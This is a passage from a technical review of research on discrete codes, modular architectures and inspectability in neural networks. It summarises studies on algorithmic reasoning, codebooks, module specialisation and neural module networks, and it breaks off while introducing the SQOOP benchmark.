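How much snapping helps depends on how accurate each step is. Suppose the errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 25 steps without snapping, their sum has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{25} = 0.5$, and the count rounds to the right number 68% of the time. With snapping, a step goes wrong only if its error exceeds 0.5, which happens about once in 1.7 million steps. If the standard deviation is 0.3, roughly one step in ten snaps to a wrong number. Snapping then barely helps, because the count after 25 steps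 is right 27% of the time with it and 26% without it.

A person can also check a code against the correct intermediate result if they know what the code stands for. In Li's chains the designer fixed the meanings in advance, but when a network learns its own codes, the reader has to work out what they mean.

### An attention network that imitates textbook algorithms

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained a network to imitate six algorithms on graphs (nodes connected by edges). These include breadth-first search, which explores a graph layer by layer from a starting node, and Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths. The training data include each algorithm's intermediate states, known as hints, as well as its final answers.

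The network is a single attention-based processor that runs once for each step of the algorithm. In each run, every node scores its neighbours, takes a message from the highest-scoring one, $j$, and combines it with its own state. The processor then snaps the result to one of a fixed set of states:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \text{Snap}\big(F(x_i,\, V x_j)\big)$$

Here $F$ is a small ordinary network, and edges have discrete states too. Training uses the Gumbel-softmax, as in Li's experiment, with a temperature that falls from 3.0 to 0.01.

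Taking a message from only one neighbour ("hard" attention) matters for large graphs. If the right neighbour scores 5 points higher than each of the others, ordinary attention gives it 91% of the weight among 16 neighbours but only 8% among 1,600, while hard attention picks it in both cases.

Edge lengths can take any value, so converting them to discrete states would lose information. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova therefore keep them outside the discrete states. The lengths affect only which neighbour a node attends to, and the states determine whether the network keeps a number, increases it by one or passes it on to be added elsewhere. The network has to learn which lengths to add, but not how to add them.

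Training used graphs with at most 16 nodes, and testing used graphs with up to 1,600. The discrete network scored 100% on all six algorithms at every size, averaged over five seeds. The table gives scores for the stronger of two baselines, the Pointer Graph Network, which has no such discrete states.

| Algorithm | Nodes right, 16-node graphs, % | Whole graphs right, 16 nodes, % | Nodes right, 1,600-node graphs, % | Whole graphs right, 1,600 nodes, % |
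|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100 | 100 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Depth-first search | 82.0 | 19.9 | 23.1 | 0.0 |
| Shortest paths | 99.3 | 89.5 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
| Minimum spanning tree | 96.4 | 69.9 | 66.8 | 0.0 |
| Independent set | 99.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 5.2 |
| Eccentricity | – | 100 | – | 83.0 |

In breadth-first search, 98.5% sounds good, but it leaves an average of 24 wrong nodes in a graph of 1,600.

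The baseline is a different network, so this comparison changes more than discreteness. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tested their own processor without the snapping, and it did no better than the baselines on any task. This second comparison is more relevant here because it varies discreteness while keeping the architecture fixed, but the 2024 version of the paper reports it in one sentence with no figures. Discrete states are also not always necessary, since an earlier method with continuous states, Hint-ReLIC, also scored 100% on depth-first search in a separate test on 64-node graphs.

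A single processor also learned all six algorithms together, again with perfect scores. Only the layers that translate inputs and outputs differed between tasks. A network can therefore work reliably on much larger inputs without a separate module for each task. However, this one does keep the edge lengths separate from the states, which is a narrow interface like those in modular designs.

Discrete states also let a person check the network exhaustively. With hard attention, a node's next state depends only on its own state and one message. Breadth-first search needs two node states and two edge states, so there are at most $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations of a node's state, its chosen neighbour's state and the state of the edge between them. A person can run them all and compare the results with the algorithm. The edges need a similar check. The attention does too, because the network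 must use edge lengths only to choose between neighbours whose states rank equally.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova made these checks by hand on their trained networks and conclude that the networks will follow the algorithms on graphs of any size. This is a much stronger form of inspectability than a good probe score, because it lets us predict the network's behaviour on untested inputs. This inspectability depends as much on hard attention and the separate treatment of edge lengths as on the snapping.

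### Continuous and discrete versions of a recurrent Transformer

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on what happens without snapping. The researchers trained Transformers to solve systems of equations modulo 23. For example, if $x_7 = 20$ and $x_{42} = 2$, then $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42} = 22$, and later equations can use $x_{23}$. Training problems had up to 32 variables and test problems up to 128. A problem counted as solved only if every value was right.

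Altabaa and colleagues' network applies the same Transformer block repeatedly. Each pass should solve the equations whose inputs are known from earlier passes, and training penalises wrong values after every pass. In the continuous version, the vectors from one pass go directly into the next. The discrete version adds a step called anchoring, which converts each vector into four codes, for the type of symbol, the variable's name, the operation and the value, and then adds up the learned vectors for those codes. The next pass starts from this sum.

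A Transformer that gave all the answers directly solved only small problems. Another that wrote out its steps was nearly perfect up to 32 variables and handled about 40, but then got worse quickly. The continuous recurrent version did better, though it gradually lost accuracy as the problems grew, and the discrete version did considerably better still.

The last two versions share a recurrent design and a step-by-step training signal, so they differ mainly in whether their intermediate results are discrete. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Altabaa and colleagues report each method at its own best settings. Snapping also let them train each pass on the correct codes from the previous pass, which kept early mistakes from corrupting the later training signal, and part of the gain may come from this easier training. The choice of position encoding also mattered a great deal, even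 with discrete codes.

Altabaa and colleagues attribute the continuous version's decline to accumulating noise. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, but they didn't measure the noise. One could test the explanation by recording how far the continuous vectors lie from the nearest valid combination of codes after each pass. If noise is the cause, that distance should grow before the first wrong answers appear.

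They also addressed the main weakness of snapping, which is that a wrong code passes to the next step unchanged. During training they randomly corrupted some of the values, so the network had to learn to detect and correct them. It then solved nearly all problems at every size up to 128 variables. Correcting errors required a block of four layers, while two had been enough without it. The network can recalculate a wrong value only because the equations stay in the input. In Li's chains, each step receives only the current state and new inputs, so an earlier mistake cannot be corrected.

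To find out what the network had learned, Altabaa and colleagues took a two-layer discrete version and changed one part of an equation at a time. For sums of three variables, they found a clear division of labour:

1. In the first layer, separate groups of attention heads (attention operations that run side by side) copy the names of the three variables to the place where the answer belongs.
2. In the second layer, other groups use those names to look up the variables' values.
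3. The final MLP adds the values using terms of the form $\cos(2\pi a(x+y+z)/23)$. These repeat whenever the sum grows by 23, so they take care of the remainder automatically.

The network developed this specialisation without any designed modules. The analysis also traced the network's 40 errors on about 23,000 test problems to specific steps, with 30 in the addition, nine in finding the variables and one in looking up a value.

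Still, the codes make the state readable only between passes. To understand the addition within a pass, the researchers had to run all $23^3 = 12{,}167$ combinations of three values and apply a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. The network they analysed was discrete and came from the best of several training runs. They didn't analyse the continuous version, so we don't know whether it would have been harder to read.

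### Codebooks: readability without a test of generalisation

An earlier study, *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023), did compare codes with ordinary neurons. It inserted a codebook, a learned list of vectors, into trained Transformers after the attention heads, the MLPs or both. The codebook replaces each output with the sum of the $k$ most similar vectors on its list, and the network then trains further to adapt to this restriction. The basic architecture stays the same, so the study varies discreteness fairly directly.

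One test used a system with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. The Transformer read each state as a pair of digits and had to produce valid sequences.

| Location of codebooks | Codes used at once ($k$) | Correct next digits, % | Valid transitions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 96.8 |
| Attention | 1 | 46.3 | 96.4 |
| Attention and MLPs | 1 | 45.3 | 63.7 |
| Attention and MLPs | 4 | 46.0 | 76.3 |
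| Attention and MLPs | 16 | 46.3 | 91.5 |
| Attention and MLPs | 128 | 46.4 | 95.8 |

The restriction barely affected the share of correct next digits, which is low anyway because the next state is partly random. Valid transitions are a better measure, and they became much less common when each codebook in the attention heads and MLPs could use only one code.

Tamkin and colleagues examined the same network for readability. Codes identified the current state with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best single neurons at the same rate of detection. Each MLP layer had 128 neurons, but the codes distinguished the 100 states and also hundreds of combinations of a state and a digit. Replacing the MLP codes for one state with those for another shifted the predictions largely to the new state, which showed that the codes had a causal role. The codes were far more readable than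 neurons, but the network made an invalid transition more than a third of the time.

Language models lost less accuracy, but the loss was still substantial. A model with 410 million weights predicted 50.5% of next tokens (words or parts of words) correctly without codebooks and 46.7% with codebooks on its attention heads. A model with only 160 million weights and no codebooks did as well as the larger model with codebooks. However, codes were over 30% more precise than the best neurons at detecting simple text patterns, such as years beginning with 2. This comparison favours the codes somewhat, because the researchers had picked ones that looked easy to interpret. They could also change what a model wrote about by activating particular codes. In a small model trained on children's stories, activating the codes for dragons increased the share of stories that mentioned a dragon from 2.5% to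 65%.

Tamkin and colleagues showed that discrete codes can make a network more readable but less accurate. They didn't test longer chains or new combinations, so their results provide little evidence about compositional generalisation.

### What discrete codes require

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained their network on correct intermediate results, and Altabaa and colleagues did the same with their recurrent versions. These results are easy to generate for a textbook algorithm, but nobody has them for most practical tasks.

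Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also tried training without hints, but only on breadth-first search, because it suits their design especially well. They searched over many settings and never achieved a perfect validation score, but they could still work out how the best networks operated. A network with $k$ node states used them roughly as labels for distance from the starting node. This method broke down at distances greater than $k$, so it would fail on larger graphs. This is good evidence that discrete states a person can interpret don't by themselves produce generalisation.

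They suggest using as few states as possible. A network with only two node states can't give each distance its own label, so it can't use this shortcut. With so few states, they argue, a perfect score on sufficiently varied validation data would imply that the network works on graphs of any size. However, such a network is hard to train.

Some calculations also fit discrete states poorly. With hard attention, a node cannot average its neighbours' values in one step, as it easily can with ordinary attention. Keeping continuous quantities separate, as with edge lengths, works if the designer knows which operations the task needs. The good results may therefore be partly due to designs that already match the task. The states in the graph experiments come from the algorithms being learned, and the four kinds of code in the recurrent Transformer match the parts of an equation. Codes that recorded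 only whether a number was odd or even would remove noise just as well, but would make the sums impossible to compute.

It is also unclear whether modules add anything once a network has good codes. Neither Rodionov and Prokhorenkova nor Altabaa and colleagues compared a modular design with an undivided one, and Li's comparison of designs used snapping throughout. To separate the two effects, one could train modular and undivided networks of the same size on Li's chains, each with and without snapping. If THEIA kept its advantage without snapping, modularity would explain some of that advantage. If all the designs failed without it, the codes would be essential, and modules might matter mainly for how well a network trains with codes. The flat networks could even improve without snapping, because its biased gradient may have caused their collapse.

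## Experiments with known sub-tasks: whether separate parts take on separate jobs

A comparison between modular and undivided networks tests the value of specialisation only if the modules do different jobs. THEIA's engines seem to, but Li chose which inputs each engine received. Other researchers have varied the wiring, the routing or the training and checked what each part learned to do. They mostly use artificial tasks whose sub-tasks they know in advance, so they can score how well a part does one job and how badly it does the others.

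### How narrow the connection has to be

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two sub-networks of 100 neurons each and gave each one a different handwritten digit. The network had to identify one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. Each sub-network can recognise its own digit alone and needs only one bit from the other sub-network, which indicates whether the other digit is odd or even.

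Within a sub-network, every neuron connects to every other. Between the sub-networks, only a fraction $p$ of the $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ possible connections in each direction exists. A common score for structural modularity, $Q$, is the share of connections that lie inside modules, minus the share that would lie there if the wiring were random. With $N$ neurons per sub-network, there are $2N^2$ connections inside the two sub-networks and $2pN^2$ between them, so the share inside is $1/(1+p)$. Random wiring would put half of the connections inside. This gives

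$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

The score is 0 when every possible connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the connections between the sub-networks disappear.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. The bottleneck measure passes each sub-network's output through just five neurons and retrains only the weights after them, to name either the sub-network's own digit or its neighbour's. Without the five-neuron squeeze, the retrained weights could name the digit even if the sub-network's own weights were random, so a good score would mean little. The weight-mask measure keeps the 5% of weights that are most useful for recognising one digit and counts how many of them lie in each sub-network. The correlation measure checks whether a sub-network's activity stays the same when only the other digit changes. Each measure $M$ then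 gives a specialisation score:

$$\frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

For example, a sub-network that supports 90% accuracy on its own digit and 30% on its neighbour's scores 0.5.

| Connections in each direction | $p$ | $Q$ | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | Little or none |
| 1,760 | 0.176 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 1,100 | 0.11 | 0.40 | Weight-mask measure begins to rise substantially |
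| 100 | 0.01 | 0.49 | Bottleneck and correlation measures begin to rise |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 | Highest on all three measures |

On two of the three measures, specialisation appeared only above a $Q$ of about 0.49. The sub-networks of a network with a $Q$ of 0.35 may therefore not divide the work at all, even though 0.35 looks strongly modular on a scale that ends at 0.5. The requirement is also more extreme than it looks on this scale, because going from 0.49 to 0.4999 means removing 99 of the last 100 connections. Specialisation probably required so few connections because even 100 can carry far more than one bit, and nothing in the training discouraged a sub-network from using the extra capacity.

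Each sub-network received only its own digit as external input, so the wiring matched the task. Even so, the sub-networks did not specialise until the interface was extremely narrow.

The journal version, Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with modules of 25 neurons and added a test that disables one module at a time. Specialisation was still weak at a $Q$ above 0.4. The new experiments looked for other conditions that matter, and found several:

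- When the two digits were strongly correlated, the modules did not specialise, because one digit already gave away a lot about the other.
- Specialisation was stronger when the modules' inputs came from different datasets, handwritten digits and handwritten letters.
- When both modules saw both digits, specialisation was much weaker, and depended mainly on the size of the modules. They divided the work once a single module had too few neurons to recognise both digits.

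How specialised the modules were also changed as the network processed an input, depending on when and how much information passed between them. A label such as "the module for the first digit" may therefore be accurate at one step and misleading a few steps later.

Accuracy on the task rose with the number of connections between the modules, so the most specialised networks tended to be the least accurate. Béna and Goodman attributed this to those networks having fewer weights. They did not test new combinations, so their results do not show whether specialisation helps with them.

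### Learning which module should do what

A network may also have to learn which module should handle which input. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on tasks made up of known rules. In the simplest version, the input is two numbers and a label $c$, and the label selects one of $R$ rules. The correct output is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

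where each rule has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules. Mittal and colleagues devised similar rules for attention networks, where a rule determines which positions to look up and what to retrieve, and for recurrent networks, where it determines how to update a running state.

The experiments compared four network designs, three of them modular. In the modular designs, each module $m$ produces its own answer $\hat y_m$, and the network outputs the weighted sum $\sum_m p_m \hat y_m$.

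| Design | What determines the weights $p_m$ |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, as there is only one module |
| Modular | Confidence scores that the modules learn to compute from the whole input |
| Modular, routed by label | A learned function of the label $c$ alone |
| Ideally routed | The label itself, with one module per rule |

All the modular networks had as many modules as there were rules, a number that a designer would rarely know in practice. Only the ideally routed network also received the correct assignment of rules to modules.

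Training can go wrong in two ways. In collapse, some modules go unused while others handle several rules. If all $R$ rules are equally common and module $m$ gets a share $p(m)$ of the work, one measure of collapse is

$$C = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

which is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if any module does none. The other problem is poor specialisation, where every module contributes a little to every rule. One measure of this is

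$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m; r)}{\log R}$$

where $I(m; r)$ is the information that the choice of module gives about the rule. Mittal and colleagues also measured how far the assignment was from one module per rule, and whether a module's share of the work changed when its rule became more or less common.

Suppose a network has four modules for four rules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles two, and module 3 is idle. Then $C = 1$, the worst possible value. The choice of module carries 1.5 bits of information about the rule, out of a possible 2, so $S = 0.25$. Random routing uses all modules equally, so $C = 0$, but the choice of module carries no information about the rule, so $S = 1$. A network needs low values on both measures.

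The ideally routed networks won most of the comparisons and also learned faster. Ordinary modular networks beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin, and with few rules the monolithic networks were sometimes better. Specialisation helped most on tasks with many rules, but on those tasks collapse was also worst and the learned routing was furthest from the ideal. Routing by the label alone helped somewhat, but the same problems remained.

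The ordinary modular design can represent the ideal solution, so the shortfall comes from training, not the architecture. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each network, and better settings might narrow the difference. They suggest penalties that spread work evenly across modules, which some designers of mixture-of-experts language models already use. Such a penalty should reduce collapse, but it won't necessarily produce specialisation, because random routing also spreads work evenly.

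The advantage of ideal routing also held on unfamiliar data, either inputs with a wider spread of values or sequences of a different length. In the recurrent version, each step of a sequence can use a different rule, so a longer sequence is a longer chain of familiar operations. This is fairly direct evidence that correct specialisation helps with longer chains. But the researchers supplied that specialisation, and an engineer who can tell a network which rule applies to each input has already decomposed much of the task.

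### Searching for modules in undivided networks

Even if modules often fail to specialise, undivided networks may still develop specialised parts. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for such parts with weight masks. They froze a trained network's weights and learned which ones they could set to zero without harming performance on a chosen sub-task. The remaining weights are the part of the network that does that sub-task. The researchers gave the networks no decomposition, but they had to choose which sub-tasks to search for.

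Csordás and colleagues checked whether networks use different weights for different operations and reuse the same weights when an operation is repeated. They tested the first property on networks that could add or multiply two-digit numbers. The two operations shared many weights in the input and output layers but fewer in the layers between, so there was some specialisation. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

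To test reuse, they trained networks to compute both $a + b$ and $c + d$ modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One addition circuit would be enough for both. After training, they found the weights needed for $a + b$, deleted them, and measured how well the networks could still compute each sum.

| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on $a+b$, % | Accuracy on $c+d$, % |
|---|---|---|---|
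| Feedforward | Those for $a+b$ | 20 | 94 |
| Feedforward | Those for $c+d$ | 92 | 21 |
| Recurrent | Those for $a+b$ | 2 | 100 |
| Recurrent | Those for $c+d$ | 99 | 2 |

The networks had learned addition twice, using separate weights for each sum, so deleting the weights for one left the other working. By most definitions this makes them very modular, but it is the wrong kind of modularity for handling new combinations, because whatever one circuit learns about addition is unavailable to the other. Weight sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it is hard for ordinary networks to send different data to the same circuit, because the weights that move the data also transform them.

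They also used masks to study new combinations. The SCAN dataset consists of commands such as "jump twice", which the network must translate into "JUMP JUMP". They first trained a recurrent network and a Transformer on commands of every kind, then learned a mask using only a restricted set, such as one in which "jump" never appears with other words. With the mask applied, accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. The masked network should still have been able to translate "jump twice" if "twice" used the same weights for every verb. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for "JUMP". Similarly, masks learned on easy mathematics problems did worse on hard ones of the same type.

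This shows that some combinations depended on their own weights, but it doesn't quite show that the network had no general circuit for "twice". Learning a mask removes every weight that the restricted set doesn't need, and those weights might include the connections between "jump" and a working shared circuit.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) make a related criticism in *Break It Down*, that Csordás and colleagues never searched for a subnetwork that performs an operation such as "repeat". In their own study, they looked for the components of a compound rule, such as one shape being both inside another and touching it. They trained a network only on the compound rule, by having it pick the one image out of four that broke the rule. They then learned a mask for one component, such as "inside". If the network computes the components separately, the masked subnetwork should do well when the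 answer depends on "inside" and badly when it depends on "touching". Deleting that subnetwork should have the reverse effect.

The researchers planned to test two residual networks and a vision Transformer on images, and BERT-Small, a small Transformer language model, on applying grammatical rules to sentences. They left out the vision Transformer because it never reached 90% accuracy on any of the tasks. Residual and attention-based networks were therefore never tested on the same tasks, so the results cannot show which kind is more modular.

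The remaining networks mostly showed the expected pattern, though not always for both components. In one residual network, a small, separate subnetwork tested whether the shapes touched, while the test for the number of shapes was more spread out. Pretraining made the grammatical components more reliably separate in language models, but it did not help with images.

Learning a mask is a form of training, and it can find useful subnetworks even among random weights. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on untrained networks. In three cases, including the one for the number of shapes, the results did not differ significantly from those of the trained network. The other results did differ, which is good evidence that undivided networks can separate sub-tasks without help from the architecture.

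Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that whether this separation improves generalisation is still an open question. They give the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately but is strongly biased towards labelling objects red. It might label a blue circle red, even though its internal structure is perfectly compositional.

### Modules that single neurons do not show

All these methods look for separate neurons or separate weights. Two jobs can also be separate in a less obvious way. Suppose that two neurons hold

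$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a - b$$

where $a$ matters only for one task and $b$ only for another. Both neurons respond to both quantities, and disabling either one harms both tasks. But the sum $h_1 + h_2 = 2a$ contains only $a$, and the difference $h_1 - h_2 = 2b$ contains only $b$. If one removes the direction $(1, 1)$ from the activity, instead of a neuron, only the task that needs $a$ suffers.

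*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) searches for such directions. It compares three ways of dividing a layer's activity: into groups of neurons, into groups of perpendicular directions (a rotation of the neurons' axes), and into groups of directions at any angle. The clearest results come from recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks from neuroscience. In one task, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. The score in the table is high if removing each group harms one task and spares the other.

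| Division of the activity | Networks with softplus neurons | Networks with tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus and tanh are functions that convert a neuron's input into its output. A tanh neuron's output levels off for large inputs, while a softplus neuron's output keeps growing. The tanh networks have no modules when modularity is measured by single neurons. Saha and colleagues also searched for the best possible grouping of neurons, but it scored only 0.08. The same networks are moderately modular when modularity is measured by directions.

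The paper reports a similar pattern in larger networks. In an image network called Swin-Base, searching for similar images along the "style" directions found images of the same style 16 times as often as searching along the "content" directions. With groups of neurons, the ratio was only 1.1. In language models, grammar and meaning were also easier to separate using directions than using groups of neurons. This evidence is weaker because it comes from measuring which items the network represents as similar, not from damaging one ability and checking the other.

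The main exception was the ResNet family of residual image networks, in which none of the three methods could easily isolate style. This seems to support the view that residual networks are harder to inspect, but residual connections alone can't be the cause, because Swin-Base, a Transformer, has them too.

A researcher who examined only single neurons would wrongly conclude that many undivided networks can't be inspected, because single neurons are the wrong units to examine. However, Saha and colleagues had to specify the two functions in advance and train the division on examples of each, whereas the designer of a network like THEIA already knows where to look. A flexible enough division might also create a separation that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues ran control experiments to test this and concluded that the structure was already present. They leave open whether networks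 that are modular in this sense generalise better.

### Noise that makes networks modular

The difference between tanh and softplus neurons fits with a result in Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They trained densely connected networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input, $y_i = f_i(x_i)$. A modular solution would have four separate channels. With ordinary training, the networks instead mixed the inputs in the early layers and separated them again later, which gives equally correct answers.

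Qian and colleagues then added random noise to each neuron's output $h$ during training, with a variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. When $\alpha = 0$ and all neurons received equal noise, the networks stayed mixed. When neurons with outputs of larger magnitude received more noise ($\alpha = 1$ or $2$), the networks developed four separate channels without being given the decomposition.

Part of the reason can be seen from the error that noise adds in a network with one hidden layer:

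$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, |h_j|^\alpha$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to output $i$, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$, the activity drops out and only the sum of squared weights remains. That sum is the same whether each neuron carries one signal or a rotated mixture of several, so mixing adds no penalty. With a larger $\alpha$, each neuron's activity matters, and mixing can increase the penalty. But this kind of noise wasn't enough on its own to separate the signals, since they stayed mixed in linear networks even with $\alpha = 2$.

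The formula also suggests that adding the sum to the training objective as a penalty could produce the effect without noise. This worked well with neurons whose output keeps growing, but much less well with tanh neurons. So in both papers, tanh neurons produced less modularity at the level of single neurons. Because Qian and colleagues' measure is based on the wiring, it might have missed channels that were separate only along rotated directions.

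Training with the penalty takes a lot of data. To learn that $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, the network needs examples in which each of the other inputs changes. Qian and colleagues estimate that, with $D$ inputs, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $D\,m^D$, where $m$ is the number needed to learn a function of one input. If $m$ is 10, that is about 200 examples for two inputs and 40,000 for four, ignoring constant factors. If the decomposition were known in advance, about 10 would be enough. Their experiments showed the same exponential growth. For tasks with many parts, learning the right modules from data alone may therefore be impractical, even with a training method that favours them.

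### Readable components and new combinations

A separate experiment by Qian and colleagues comes closest to testing inspectability and compositional generalisation in the same networks. This time they supplied the right decomposition themselves. Each function to be learned transforms the two inputs separately, adds the results and then transforms the sum:

$$y = g\big(u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2)\big)$$

The modular network had one module for each input, followed by layers that combined the two results. A dense network had the same number of neurons and layers but no separate modules. A third network had the modular network's narrow shape, but its first layer mixed the two inputs.

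One of the functions was a bell-shaped surface, $y = e^{-2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)}$. The networks were trained only on points where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same sign, and tested on points where the signs differed. Training therefore included positive and negative values of each input, but not in the combinations used for the test. The modular network was nearly as accurate on the new combinations as on the familiar ones, while the other two were much less accurate on the new combinations than on the familiar ones. Randomly generated functions gave the same result.

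The third network also had a narrow interface but failed, so narrowness alone does not explain the modular network's success. The modular network succeeded because each module received only one input. The third network is a better control than anything in Li's experiment, though there was still no test of modules with the wrong inputs, or of a function that cannot be split in this way.

The modular network was also easy to inspect. For the bell-shaped surface, the correct component functions are $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and plots of the modules' outputs showed exactly these curves, apart from their scale and a constant. But a module with too few layers may compute only part of its function, even when the designer has divided the task correctly. In a related test with four functions, single-layer modules left part of the calculation to the dense layers after them, while modules with two or more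 layers computed their functions almost entirely.

In about two or three of every 20 runs, the modular network found a different solution and failed on the new combinations. In the simplest form of this solution, each module outputs $x^2$ for positive inputs but $-x^2$ for negative ones, and the later layers use only the absolute value of the modules' total. The total is 0.5 at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $-0.5$ at $(-0.5, -0.5)$, so the network correctly gives $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, in both cases. But at $(0.5, -0.5)$ the two outputs cancel, and the network gives $e^0 = 1$ instead of 0.37. Qian and colleagues dropped the five best and five worst of the 20 runs before averaging, so their averages exclude these failures.

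These failed networks had the same wiring as the successful ones, fitted the training data equally well, and were just as easy to read, so readability didn't cause the good generalisation. It could still be useful, because a person could see the reversed curve in a plot of the module's output and work out that the network will be wrong when the signs differ. They could then reject a bad run without test data in which the signs differ. But they would need to know, or guess, that the true function is symmetrical, since both solutions fit the training data.

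Qian and colleagues did not combine their two experiments by testing whether networks that became modular through noise also handle new combinations well. That test would be worthwhile because no designer would have supplied the decomposition.

Grammar is another source of decompositions. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) studied models in which each word has its own small trainable component. The grammar of a text determines how the components connect, so "Alice moved to the park" becomes a circuit in which the component for "moved to" acts on those for "Alice" and "park". The models answered questions such as "Is Andrew in the park?" about short stories in which people move between places. The components were neural networks in some models and simulated quantum circuits in others.

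On longer stories than those in training, and on stories with synonyms, the models scored about 0.9 to 0.97 in training and 0.7 to 0.8 in testing. Guessing would give 0.5. Duneau combines the two accuracies into one score:

$$\text{score} = \big(1 - 2\,(\text{acc}_{\text{train}} - \text{acc}_{\text{test}})\big) \times \text{acc}_{\text{train}}$$

A model with accuracy of 0.95 in training and 0.75 in testing would score 0.57. If test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, the drop is set to zero. The actual scores were about 0.52 for longer stories and 0.65 for synonyms. The two kinds of model differed more clearly on familiar words in new combinations, where the quantum models scored above 0.6 and the neural ones at most 0.5. One type of neural model did no better than guessing on the test stories.

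These models received a sensible decomposition but still had a considerable generalisation gap. Generalisation also varied among models with the same grammatical structure, so the structure alone did not determine it. The study included no undivided network for comparison, so we can't tell whether the grammatical structure helped.

The structure did help Duneau explain a failure. She ran small fragments of the circuits from a quantum model, such as a single person moving to a single place, and compared the results. The model was poor at distinguishing who had entered a place. Its answers fitted the question "Is somebody in the park?" better than "Is Andrew in the park?". This often gives the right answer in a short story, but a longer story is more likely to put someone else in the park, and the model tended to go wrong in those cases. An obvious next step would be to train on more short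 stories in which the wrong person is in the park. If accuracy on long stories then improved, inspection would have led to better generalisation, but only because a person acted on the findings.

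## Image tasks: hand-designed modules against residual and attention networks

Duneau's models used the grammar of a text to decide how to connect small trained components. Computer vision researchers had used a similar method years earlier to answer questions about pictures. Other researchers then compared these module networks with residual and attention networks on new combinations, and checked whether the modules performed the tasks they were named after.

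### Answering a question with modules

A neural module network has a set of small networks and connects some of them in a layout that depends on the question. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015), the layout comes from a grammatical analysis of the question. In a second version, described in *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), the network learns to choose between several candidate layouts.

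Suppose a picture shows a circle with a square and a triangle above it and a star below it, and the question is "How many shapes are above the circle?" The layout is count(relate[above](find[circle])), and the modules run from the inside out:

1. The find module scores how well each region $k$ of the picture matches "circle". It computes $a \cdot \sigma(Bv + Cw_k + d)$, where $w_k$ describes the region, $v$ is a vector learned for the word, $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero, and training determines the other quantities. Rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the scores $h_k$ might be 0.97 for the circle and 0.02 for each other shape.
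2. The relate module does a similar calculation for "above", with its own weights and an extra term based on $\sum_k h_k w_k$. This sum mostly describes the circle, because the circle has the highest score. The new scores might be 0.95 for the square, 0.93 for the triangle, and 0.03 each for the circle and the star.
3. The count module adds up the scores and gets 1.94, which rounds to 2.

The example is simplified, and its adding module comes from later work. Attention weights are usually forced to sum to one, but these scores must not be, or the count would always be 1. *Learning to Reason* (2017) describes a later module network that uses the same kind of layout for "how many" questions.

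The module names are only labels. Training uses pictures, questions and final answers, and nothing in it requires the find[circle] module to look for circles. Andreas and colleagues expected modules to specialise anyway, because the same module has to work in many layouts.

Their first test used 244 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes. The module network got 90.6% right, against 65.3% for an undivided network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When they left questions that needed six modules out of the training data, the network still answered 89.7% of them correctly. This is good evidence that the network generalises to longer questions, although the parser supplied the right layout each time.

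On ordinary photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, compared with 53.7% for an undivided network. Adding a recurrent network that read the whole question raised the modules' score to 54.8%. But the recurrent network bypasses the modules, so their outputs no longer fully explain the answer.

### Held-out pairs of objects

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced a stricter test called SQOOP. Each picture contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether an object X has a given relation (left of, right of, above or below) to a different object Y. With 36 possible objects and four relations, there are $36 \times 35 \times 4 = 5{,}040$ questions.

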